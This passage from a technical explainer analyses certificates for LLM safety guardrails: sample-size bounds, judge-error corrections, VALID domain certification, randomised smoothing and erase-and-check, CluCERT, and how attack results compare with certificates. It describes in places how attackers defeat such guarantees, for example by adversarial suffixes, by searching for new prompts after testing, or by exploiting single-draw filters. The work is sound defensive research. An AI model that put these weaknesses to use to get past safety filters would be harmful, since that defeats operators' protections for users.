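Testing several versions of a system and keeping one that passes causes a similar problem, because each version has its own chance of passing by luck. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026), which certifies the instructions given to a judge model, divides the permitted error by the number of candidate instructions. With ten candidates and a total permitted error of 1%, each would need 688 clean samples instead of 459.

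The bound depends on whether the tester measures harmful responses as a share of passed responses or of all responses. If the filter passes 70% of responses and fewer than 1% of the passed responses are harmful, then fewer than 0.7% of all responses are both harmful and passed. Either bound applies to a single response, so repeated attempts raise the chance that at least one harmful response passes.

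### One prompt or one mix of prompts

A certificate applies only to the prompt that was tested, and it depends on sampling settings such as temperature. Nazeri and colleagues sampled one model's responses to the same prompt at two temperatures and found no harmful responses at 0.7 but four at 1.0.

Testers can cover more prompts by drawing a new one for each sample. *Lumos* (2025) describes this approach, in which the tester specifies a distribution of prompts, draws from it independently and calculates an interval for the share of safe responses. The 459-sample calculation still applies, but p is now an average over the distribution.

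The average harmful rate, like the average survival rate of attack suffixes, can be low even when one prompt always fails. If one of 1,000 equally likely prompts always draws a harmful response and the others never do, the average harmful rate is 0.1%, and a test with 459 samples has a 63% chance of finding no harmful responses. The resulting certificate of "below 1%" would be true, but it would offer no protection against an attacker who knew the bad prompt.

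*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) points out that the certified distribution may contain adversarial prompts, and one of its test sets consists of attempts to bypass models' safety training. But the certificate holds only if the prompt distribution, system prompt, model and sampling settings stay the same. An attacker who searches for a new prompt after the test changes the prompt distribution, and no number of clean samples from the old distribution can rule out a successful attack.

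### Adding up response probabilities

Sampling is a slow way to find rare responses. A tester with access to the model's token probabilities can instead calculate the probability of a complete response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. If the tester finds several different harmful responses to a prompt, the sum of their probabilities is a lower bound on the harmful rate. This bound holds with certainty if the harm labels are right, and a poor search only makes it weaker. Nazeri and colleagues look for such responses by steering the model's internal activations towards harmful text, then calculate the probabilities under the original model.

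*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes lower and upper bounds on the chance of a safe response to a prompt. Its program repeatedly extends the most probable unfinished response and checks each finished one. Suppose it has found safe responses with a total probability of 60% and violating ones totalling 5%. The remaining 35% is still undetermined, so the chance of a safe response is between 60% and 95%. If the operator requires 99%, the upper bound proves that the prompt is too risky.

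Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open-weight models for privacy leaks, insecure code and toxic text. Using BEAVER, they proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as they did using a sampling method with the same budget. They also drew adversarial system prompts from a fixed distribution and concluded, with 95% confidence, that at least 42% of that distribution was risky for every model and task.

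Proving that a prompt is safe is much harder, because the safe responses found have to account for nearly all of the probability. A 200-token response whose tokens each have a probability of 0.8 has a total probability of only 4×10⁻²⁰, so for long answers a program could check billions of responses and still leave almost all of the probability unchecked. BEAVER also requires a checker that always gives the same verdict on the same response, and a randomised filter doesn't do this.

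### When the judge makes mistakes

Few testers can afford to have people read 46,000 responses, so they usually rely on a judge model. The bound then applies to the share of responses that the judge flags. If r is the true harmful rate, that share is

TPR × r + FPR × (1 − r)

Here TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and FPR is its false positive rate.

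Missed harm makes the bound too low. If the judge flags only half of the harmful responses and no harmless ones, 459 samples without a flag show that the true rate of harm is below 2%, not 1%. False alarms make the bound too high. With a false-positive rate of 2%, a perfectly safe system would get about nine flags in 459 samples and almost never receive a zero-failure certificate.

A judge that resembles the filter is especially risky, because the sample contains only responses that the filter let through. If the judge is the same deterministic model with the same threshold, it will pass all 459 responses whatever they contain. A judge that is similar but not identical might catch 90% of harmful responses in general but only 20% of those the filter let through. Zero flags would then show only that the true rate of harmful responses is below 5%. The tester therefore has to measure the judge's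 error rates on responses that passed the filter.

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, propose a correction that uses two sets of responses. People label a small set, which the judge also labels, and the comparison gives estimates of the TPR and FPR. The judge alone labels a much larger set. If the highest acceptable failure rate is a, a system exactly at that limit would have a flagged share of

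a′ = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × a

The system passes if its observed flagged share is below a stricter threshold. For a 5% chance of wrongly certifying a system at the limit, that threshold is

a′ − 1.645 × √( a′(1 − a′)/n_J + a² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − a)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ )

Here n_J is the size of the large set, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of harmful and harmless responses in the human-labelled set. The three terms under the root account for sampling error in the large set, the estimated TPR and the estimated FPR.

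Suppose the limit is 10% and people label 1,000 responses, of which 80 are harmful. The judge flags 72 of these 80 and 23 of the 920 harmless ones, so its estimated TPR is 90% and its estimated FPR is 2.5%. This makes a′ 11.25%. With 10,000 responses in the large set, the threshold is 10.2%, so the system passes if the judge flags 950 of them (9.5%).

The table shows how close to the 10% limit a system's true failure rate can be while the system still has at least an even chance of passing.

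| Labels used in the test | True failure rate with an even chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 1,000 human labels only | 8.4% |
| Human labels, plus a judge with estimated error rates | 8.8% |
| A judge whose error rates are known exactly | 9.4% |

In this example, the 10,000 extra judgements add little because most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the judge's error rates. Feng and colleagues call the difference between the last two rows the "oracle gap", and the main way to narrow it is to use a larger human-labelled set. They also prove that if the judge's TPR is low enough or its FPR is high enough, the corrected test is worse than a test that uses only the human labels.

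Feng and colleagues certified small toxicity classifiers on two datasets of online comments, and the chat model Alpaca-7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety-related conversations. The judges included Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The methods kept the rate of wrongful certification at about the intended 5%. When the judge was good, the corrected test also passed more of the systems that deserved to pass than a test using human labels alone.

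A rival method, prediction-powered inference, usually did even better at certification. It starts with the failure rate in the human-labelled set and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's flag rates on the large and small sets. Feng and colleagues prefer their own method because it shows how good the judge is and what kind of error it makes.

The correction assumes that both sets contain independent samples from the same distribution, that the judge flags harmful responses more often than harmless ones, and that the human labels are right. The tester also has to choose the judge using data from outside both sets. An attacker who changes the prompts can break the first assumption, as with any certificate of this kind, and can also change the judge's error rates.

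The guarantee against wrongful certification is also less exact for finite samples than the paper's abstract suggests, because the theorem allows an extra error that disappears only as the samples grow. For example, if the human-labelled set contains five harmful responses and the judge catches all five, the estimated TPR is 100% and its uncertainty term in the formula is zero. Yet a judge that catches only 55% of harmful responses would also catch all five about one time in 20. Feng and colleagues accept that their approximation may fail for very small calibration sets and rare failures, and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds as a future improvement.

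Developers of safety filters usually want to certify a very low failure rate. If the true rate were 0.01%, 1,000 human-labelled responses would contain a harmful one only about 10% of the time, so the tester could not estimate the TPR. False alarms are a problem even at higher failure rates. If the limit in the worked example were 1%, the threshold would be just under 2.5%. The judge flags 2.5% of harmless responses, so a perfectly safe system would fail about half the time.

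### A limit that holds for every prompt

Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, Don't Say That! Domain Certification in LLMs*, instead control how the system generates its responses. Their method, VALID, is for systems with a narrow purpose, such as a chatbot that answers only medical questions. It adds a small guide model trained only on text about the permitted subject. The guide never receives the user's prompt, so an attacker can't use the prompt to influence it directly.

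For a prompt x, the main model samples a response y of N tokens. Let L(y | x) be the probability that the main model gives this response, and G(y) the probability that the guide would produce the same text. VALID returns the response only if

L(y | x) ≤ 2^(kN) × G(y)

The setting k controls how much more likely than the guide the main model may be, per token. If the response fails the test, VALID samples another, up to T times, and then declines to answer. The theorem states that, for every possible prompt, the probability that the whole system returns y is at most

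2^(kN) × T × G(y)

The proof has two cases. If y fails the test, the system never returns it. If y passes, the main model produces it with probability at most 2^(kN) × G(y) on each try, and there are at most T tries, so the system returns y with probability at most T × 2^(kN) × G(y). The prompt does not appear in this bound, so the bound holds even for the best prompt an attacker could find. Smoothing certificates, by contrast, cover only prompts within a few changes of a given one.

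The next table gives an example with ten-token responses, k = 6 and T = 4. The main model gives each token a probability of 1/2, so L(y | x) is 2⁻¹⁰ in both rows.

| Response | Guide's probability per token | G(y) | Highest L(y \| x) that passes | Result | Bound for any prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On a permitted subject | 1/8 | 2⁻³⁰ | No limit | Returned | No limit |
| On a forbidden subject | 1/1,024 | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ | 2⁻⁴⁰ | Rejected | 2⁻³⁸, or 4×10⁻¹² |

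Under this rule, an attacker who tells the model to repeat a forbidden sentence makes that sentence very likely, so VALID rejects it. The sentence can get through only if the prompt makes it unlikely, and the attacker must then rely on the model producing it by chance.

The limit grows with N because the ratio between the two models' probabilities grows with length. In an example from Emde and colleagues, the main model assigns each token of a permitted response a probability of 0.1 and the guide assigns it 0.05. The ratio is 2 after one token but 2¹⁰⁰ after 100, so a fixed limit would reject long answers just for being long.

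The proof requires L(y | x) to be the probability that the system samples the response. If the operator changes the temperature, the calculation must use the new probabilities. At temperature 0, for example, the model's response has probability 1.

### What VALID costs in useful answers

Emde and colleagues tested VALID on Shakespeare's plays, news about computer science, and medical questions. The medical system used Llama 3 8B as its main model and a guide with 184 million parameters. Its forbidden responses were answers to questions on other subjects, such as geography. With k set so that VALID rejected 10% of permitted responses, 95% of the forbidden responses in each test had a bound below 10⁻¹⁰.

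Each of those bounds applies to a single response. To certify a whole test set, Emde and colleagues take the largest bound among its forbidden responses. In the medical test, lowering this bound to 10⁻⁵ with one try meant rejecting 15% of permitted responses.

They also measured the effect on PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions. An answer counted only if the main model chose correctly and VALID accepted the benchmark's own written answer.

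| Largest bound in the forbidden test set | PubMedQA score |
|---|---|
| No certificate | 73.4% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66.7% |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 47.7% |

Requiring the stricter certificate removed about a third of the correct answers. When VALID was used as an ordinary filter, at the setting that best separated forbidden from permitted responses, it rejected 99% of the forbidden ones and only 1% of the permitted ones. Most of the loss in useful answers therefore comes from requiring a very low proven bound, not from telling the subjects apart.

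More tries can recover some rejected answers. If each try has an independent 15% chance of rejection, three tries reduce the chance of no answer to 0.3%, while the bound only triples. But the chance of rejection depends on the prompt, and for some legitimate questions VALID may reject nearly every response.

A more basic limitation is that the guide detects what an answer is about but not whether it is harmful. Emde and colleagues expect that it often can't distinguish similar sentences with opposite meanings, so it could assign dangerous medical advice as high a likelihood as good advice. It also scores an answer without the question, so a tax chatbot's guide would give "Once a year" the same likelihood whether the user had asked how often to file a tax return or how often to shower.

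### From one response to a class of responses

An operator usually wants to know the chance of any harmful response, not of one particular wording. Emde and colleagues note that one could in principle add up the bounds for individual responses, but that there are far too many forbidden responses to list. Taking the largest bound in a finite test set avoids the sum, but it only limits the chance of each single response in that set.

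In their own example, a system handles 10 requests per second and its operator can tolerate one response per year from the forbidden test set. They suggest a limit of about 10⁻⁹, which allows each forbidden response to appear about 0.3 times a year. If the test set contains 1,000 such responses, the limits add up to about 315 appearances a year, not counting responses outside the test set.

A system can meet its limit for every response and still give a harmful answer every time. In the ten-token example, VALID accepts a forbidden response if the main model's probability of producing it is at most 2⁻⁴⁰. Suppose a prompt makes the model choose with equal probability among 16 tokens at each of the ten positions, and every resulting response is harmful. The model then has 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) possible responses, each with probability 2⁻⁴⁰. If the guide gives each of them a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰,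 VALID accepts them all. Real models rarely spread their choices so evenly, but the theorem does not rule it out.

The sum does have a simple form. For all forbidden responses of length N, the bounds add up to

2^(kN) × T × G(F_N)

where G(F_N) is the total probability that the guide produces any forbidden response of that length. This removes the need to list the responses, but the guide's total has to be extremely small. With k = 6, N = 10 and T = 4, limiting the whole class to 1% requires G(F_N) to be below about 2×10⁻²¹. To show this by sampling from the guide, a tester would need about 2×10²¹ responses without a single forbidden one. For longer responses the number is larger still.

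A stricter rule would avoid the sum by using the guide's probability alone. If the system returned a response only when G(y) was at least 2^(−kN), no prompt could produce any response below that threshold, however many such responses there were. At the same k, this rule would reject everything that VALID rejects, along with some useful answers that VALID would return. It would also protect only against texts to which the guide assigns a probability below the threshold, and an operator would still have to show that harmful responses are among them.

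## How do the certificates compare in cost and strength?

The four main kinds of certificate protect against different attackers, so their costs mean little without the changes they cover.

| Certificate | What the attacker may change | What it guarantees | One-off testing cost | Cost per query in use | Loss of usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing | A few tokens of a tested text, by replacement | The smoothed score stays at or above τ | Up to a million draws per text | About 100,000 draws at τ = 4.6×10⁻⁵ | Flags harmless texts that trigger the model on more than one noisy copy in 22,000 |
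| Erase-and-check | Up to d tokens added at the end of any text | The filter flags the attacked text at least as often as the original | One filter run per harmful test request, to measure the detection rate | Up to d + 1 filter runs | More false alarms: 2% to just under 6% of harmless prompts in the published tests |
| Statistical output bound | Nothing, because prompts must come from the tested mix | The harmful rate is below a limit | 459 clean responses for a 1% limit, 46,050 for 0.01% | None | None |
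| VALID | The whole prompt | Each single response has a capped probability | Training a guide model and choosing k | Up to T responses, each scored by the guide | One permitted subject; score on medical questions fell from 73.4% to 66.7% at a cap of 10⁻⁵ |

A statistical output bound adds no computation at run time because it leaves the system unchanged, but the tester has to repeat the sampling whenever the model or its settings change. VALID adds only modest computation if the first response passes, since the guide in the medical test had 184 million parameters, compared with 8 billion for the main model.

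Smoothing requires the most testing because each certificate covers one text and its close variants. An operator who certifies 50 harmful requests has no certificate for the 51st. Erase-and-check covers every request that the filter flags, with no further testing.

Chen and colleagues describe erase-and-check as smoothing over shortened versions of a text, with a threshold so low that one harmful version is enough to flag the text. With d = 20 there are only 21 versions, so the filter can check them all. Randomised smoothing at τ = 4.6×10⁻⁵ may depend on one noisy copy in 22,000, which the operator has to find by sampling.

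A larger radius is not always a stronger guarantee, because radii can count different units. When Chen and colleagues smoothed a GPT-4o filter with SmoothLLM's random character changes, the mean certified radius was 3.84, compared with 2.02 for random token substitution. But the 3.84 figure counts characters, and replacing one five-letter word can change five of them.

A certificate for added text also has to hold for every length up to its limit, d. Chen and colleagues give the example of a defence that deletes the last two tokens of every prompt. It removes a two-token suffix, but if the attacker adds only one token, it also deletes the last token of the request. Erase-and-check avoids this by testing every length up to d.

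### How many draws does a larger radius need?

With masking, a certificate for d changed tokens requires p_A to be at least 1 − β^d + τ. If the filter flags all n draws, the one-sided 99% Clopper–Pearson lower bound on p_A is 0.01^(1/n). The tester therefore needs

n ≥ ln(0.01) / ln(1 − β^d + τ)

The table applies this to β = 0.25 and τ = 4.6×10⁻⁵. Its last column gives β^d, the lowest possible chance that one draw is flagged after d changes when p_A is exactly 1.

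| Certified radius | Smallest p_A that is enough | Draws needed if all are flagged | Guaranteed chance of a flag on one draw, if p_A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.00% | 17 | 25% |
| 2 | 93.75% | 72 | 6.3% |
| 3 | 98.44% | 294 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 99.61% | 1,191 | 0.39% |
| 5 | 99.91% | 4,947 | 0.098% |
| 6 | 99.98% | About 23,000 | 0.024% |
| 7 | 99.9985% | About 306,000 | 0.006% |

Up to radius 6, certifying each extra token takes four to five times as many draws. The seventh token takes 13 times as many because 0.25⁷ is only slightly above τ, and no number of draws can certify an eighth.

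These are the minimum numbers of draws, and a few unflagged draws raise them sharply. If one draw in 100 goes unflagged, certifying radius 3 takes about 2,600 draws instead of 294, and radius 4 cannot be certified because p_A is too low.

Chen and colleagues used a million draws for each of 50 requests, or 50 million draws for each combination of filter and noise. The full set of certificates took about two weeks on eight NVIDIA H800 processors, or roughly 2,700 processor-hours.

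They then recalculated some of the certificates as if they had taken fewer draws, keeping the observed flag rates the same. With 100,000 draws, the mean radius did not change. With 10,000, it fell from 1.64 to 1.39 for masking and from 1.63 to 1.37 for random substitution.

The number of draws needed may explain this. These certificates used β = 0.1, for which the largest possible masking radius is 4 tokens. Reaching it takes about 85,000 draws even if all are flagged, while a radius of 3 takes about 4,800, so with 10,000 draws no text can have a radius above 3. The mean would fall by 0.25 if a quarter of the texts dropped from a radius of 4 to 3.

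A million draws were therefore more than this test needed, but they can help at β = 0.25. With 306,000 draws, the filter must flag every copy to be certified at radius 7, whereas with a million it can miss up to six.

To have 99% confidence in all 50 certificates together, rather than in each one separately, a tester could divide the permitted error of 1% by 50. This takes about 1.85 times as many draws when every draw is flagged, a small increase compared with the extra draws needed for a larger radius.

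### When the sample is too small to certify anything

A tester should calculate the best possible result before starting, because a small sample can make a certificate unattainable. This happened in *Auditable Clinical Timeline Reconstruction with Provenance-Aware Evidence Graphs* (Andrew, 2026), a study of systems that work out the order of events in synthetic clinical notes.

Andrew made 100 variants of each of 30 notes, using small random edits such as abbreviations and mistyped characters. A note received a certificate only if two lower bounds both met the 99% requirement, one on the stability of the system's answer and one on the stability of its evidence. Each bound allowed a 0.5% chance of error.

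Even 100 stable results out of 100 give a lower bound of only 94.8%, which is below the required threshold, so no note could pass. Passing required at least 528 variants per note. The certification rate was therefore zero, but Andrew warns that this is not an estimate of robustness. A separate run on a language model required a lower bound of only 95%, which 72 stable variants are enough to reach, and 5 of 20 notes passed.

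The same limit applies to smoothing, although the systems in this study were not safety filters. A tester who takes 10,000 draws at β = 0.25 cannot certify more than five tokens, however robust the filter is. But the clinical certificates cover only random edits like those in the test, while a smoothing certificate covers the worst replacements an attacker could choose.

### One draw or the average?

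A smoothing certificate covers the average score over noisy copies, so it doesn't guarantee the verdict on any single copy. In the table above, a filter with p_A = 1 has a certified radius of at least 6. After six changes, however, a version that draws only one noisy copy might flag the text just 0.024% of the time, so the attacker would almost always get through even though the certificate was correct.

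To certify one-draw use, the operator must set τ to the flag rate required of a single draw. Suppose the operator wants at least 90% of draws to flag a text after one token changes. With masking, this requires β to be at least 0.9, so the filter would have to recognise harmful requests with nine tokens in ten hidden. Even a 50% flag rate would require hiding half the tokens.

An operator who keeps the low threshold has to estimate the average for each message. If a text's smoothed score is exactly 4.6×10⁻⁵, the filter needs about 100,000 draws for a 99% chance of seeing at least one flag. It could stop at the first flag, so an ordinary harmful request would usually need only one or two draws. A harmless message would need all 100,000, which would take about 17 minutes at an assumed 100 draws per second.

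This rule would also flag many texts that seem safe. A harmless message that triggers the model on one copy in a million has about a 10% chance of being flagged at least once in 100,000 draws. False alarms also led Chen and colleagues to decide against Llama Guard 3, which had a higher false-alarm rate in their tests than a general-purpose model instructed to act as a filter.

### Fewer samples for generated answers

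Smoothing normally certifies a label, but an operator may care more about what the main model writes. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (EMNLP 2025) extends the method to generated answers by sorting each one into a category. A classifier might label answers as harmful or harmless, sort them into robot commands, or group those with the same meaning. The certificate then applies to the category rather than the exact wording.

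The paper also claims that 100 to 1,000 times fewer samples are enough "with minimal loss". Using fewer samples reduces the lower confidence bound on p_A, which gives a smaller radius. The loss depends on the noise and on how consistent the labels are. The next table shows it for the Gaussian image certificate of Cohen and colleagues at a threshold of 0.5, and for masking at β = 0.25 and τ = 4.6×10⁻⁵. All the bounds have 99% confidence.

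| Draws | Image radius if 90% of labels are right | Image radius if all labels are right | Masking radius if every draw is flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1.27σ | 3.91σ | 6 tokens |
| 1,000 | 1.15σ | 2.60σ | 3 tokens |
| 100 | 0.87σ | 1.70σ | 2 tokens |

Using 100 times fewer draws reduces the radius by only 9% for an image with 90% of labels right, but by a third for an image with every label right and by half for masked text. An average over images with mixed results could therefore show a small loss even though the most robust images lose much more. The claimed saving may not apply to text filters with a low threshold.

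The method's theory also requires a limit on the error rate of the classifier that sorts the answers. If the classifier labels 95% of answers harmless and is wrong on at most 3% of all answers, at least 92% are harmless. This limit must also hold for answers to attacked inputs, where the classifier may make more mistakes. Each sample requires a complete answer, which can take hundreds of generation steps, so the saving in time may be smaller than the saving in samples.

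Certifying answers is particularly hard when the attacker changes text. Chen and colleagues describe a version in which the smoothed score is the chance that the model gives a safe answer to a noisy copy of the prompt. With masking at β = 0.25, two changed tokens reduce the guaranteed chance to at most 6.25%. A filter can block a text even if it flags few of the noisy copies, but a guarantee that one answer in 16 will be safe is of little use. Chen and colleagues therefore call certifying a filter instead of the whole model an "ad hoc workaround".

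### How CluCERT saves time

*CluCERT* (2025), published in the proceedings of the AAAI conference in March 2026, claims tighter bounds and better efficiency than earlier certified methods. Two changes make it faster. It first uses a language model to rank the words in a text by importance and keeps a fixed number of them. It then makes noisy copies with synonyms drawn from WordNet, a lexical database, and from comparisons of word embeddings. This avoids using a language model to repair each copy, but a model still classifies every copy. If repair and classification took equally long, removing the repair would halve the time spent on each copy.

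Shortening the text weakens the guarantee because the certified radius counts changes to the shortened text, while an attacker edits the full text. Suppose the method keeps "how pick lock without key" from a longer message. An attacker replaces an unimportant word at the start of the message with one that ranks highly. The new word takes first place, the others shift back by one and "key" drops out, so a single edit changes all five positions.

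*CluCERT* also groups the noisy copies by meaning and keeps only the largest group. This can raise the share of copies with the right label, and therefore the calculated radius. But the proof limits how much an attack can change the label shares among all the copies, not among those kept.

For example, suppose 60% of copies fall in group A, which the filter always flags, and 40% in group B, which it never flags. An attack moves 25% of all copies from A to B. The flagged share of all copies falls from 60% to 35%. But B is now the larger group, so the flagged share of the copies that remain falls from 100% to zero.

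The paper's clustering theorem shows that the calculated radius does not shrink if clustering favours the right label, but not that the attacked text will produce the same largest group. The bound also multiplies the attack's greatest possible effect by a stability factor, γ, between 0 and 1. Choosing γ = 0.5 assumes that an attack can have at most half that effect, which would have to be true of the attacks the certificate is meant to cover. The method may still be faster in practice, but its radii do not give the same guarantee as those of Chen and colleagues.

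### Do the attack and certificate results bracket one number?

An attack gives an upper bound on robustness, and a certificate gives a lower bound. The gap between them is meaningful only if both bounds apply to the same system and the same permitted changes. Chen and colleagues expect better attacks and proofs to narrow the gap, but say their own two sets of results are "not directly comparable". The table shows the main differences for the token-based safeguards.

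| | Attack test | Certificate for the whole text | Certificate in the suffix setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| System tested | Chat model that answers a repaired noisy copy | Filter that labels repaired noisy copies | Filter that labels repaired noisy copies |
| What counts as robust | The response contains a refusal phrase | The smoothed score is at least 4.6×10⁻⁵ | The smoothed score is at least 4.6×10⁻⁵ |
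| Noise level, β | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Permitted change | 20 added tokens | Replaced tokens anywhere | Replaced tokens after the first ten |
| Reported result | Share of requests resisted | Mean radius | Mean radius |

With random token substitution, Llama-3 resisted 82% of attacked requests. It might have refused some texts that a filter would have missed, and some of its answers to the other 18% might have been harmless because the repair step had changed the requests. The filter's robustness to the same 20-token additions could therefore be higher or lower than 82%, so the attack result is not an upper bound on it.

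There would be a wide gap between the results even if the systems matched. With masking at β = 0.25, no certificate can cover more than seven changes, so the certified share of requests at 20 changes is zero. Covering 20 replacements at the same threshold would require a β of at least 0.61, which would hide about six in ten tokens.

A mean radius must also be converted into a share of requests before it can serve as a lower bound. A mean of 2 could describe a filter that withstands two changes to every request, or one that withstands four changes to half the requests and none to the rest. For three changes, the certified share would be 0% for the first filter and 50% for the second.

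In a fair comparison, the attack would target the smoothed filter itself, with the same noise, threshold and permitted replacements as the certificate. A text would count as a failure only if its smoothed score was below τ. At τ = 4.6×10⁻⁵, showing with 99% confidence that the score is below τ takes about 100,000 draws with no flags.

Using 100,000 draws on every text a search considers would take far too long. In a test on a deterministic filter, the shorter version of Chen and colleagues' attack scored 51,200 candidate texts per request in about 11 minutes. At the same speed, 100,000 draws per candidate would take about two years per request. A search could use fewer draws and save the full check for its best candidates, but a text that scores 0.001, more than 20 times the threshold, has a 90% chance of producing no flags in 100 draws, so it would be hard to tell from a real failure.

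The comparison would need fewer draws with a higher threshold. At τ = 0.1, 1,000 draws are enough to estimate a score near the threshold to within about 0.02. But with masking at β = 0.25, the certificate could cover only one changed token at that threshold.
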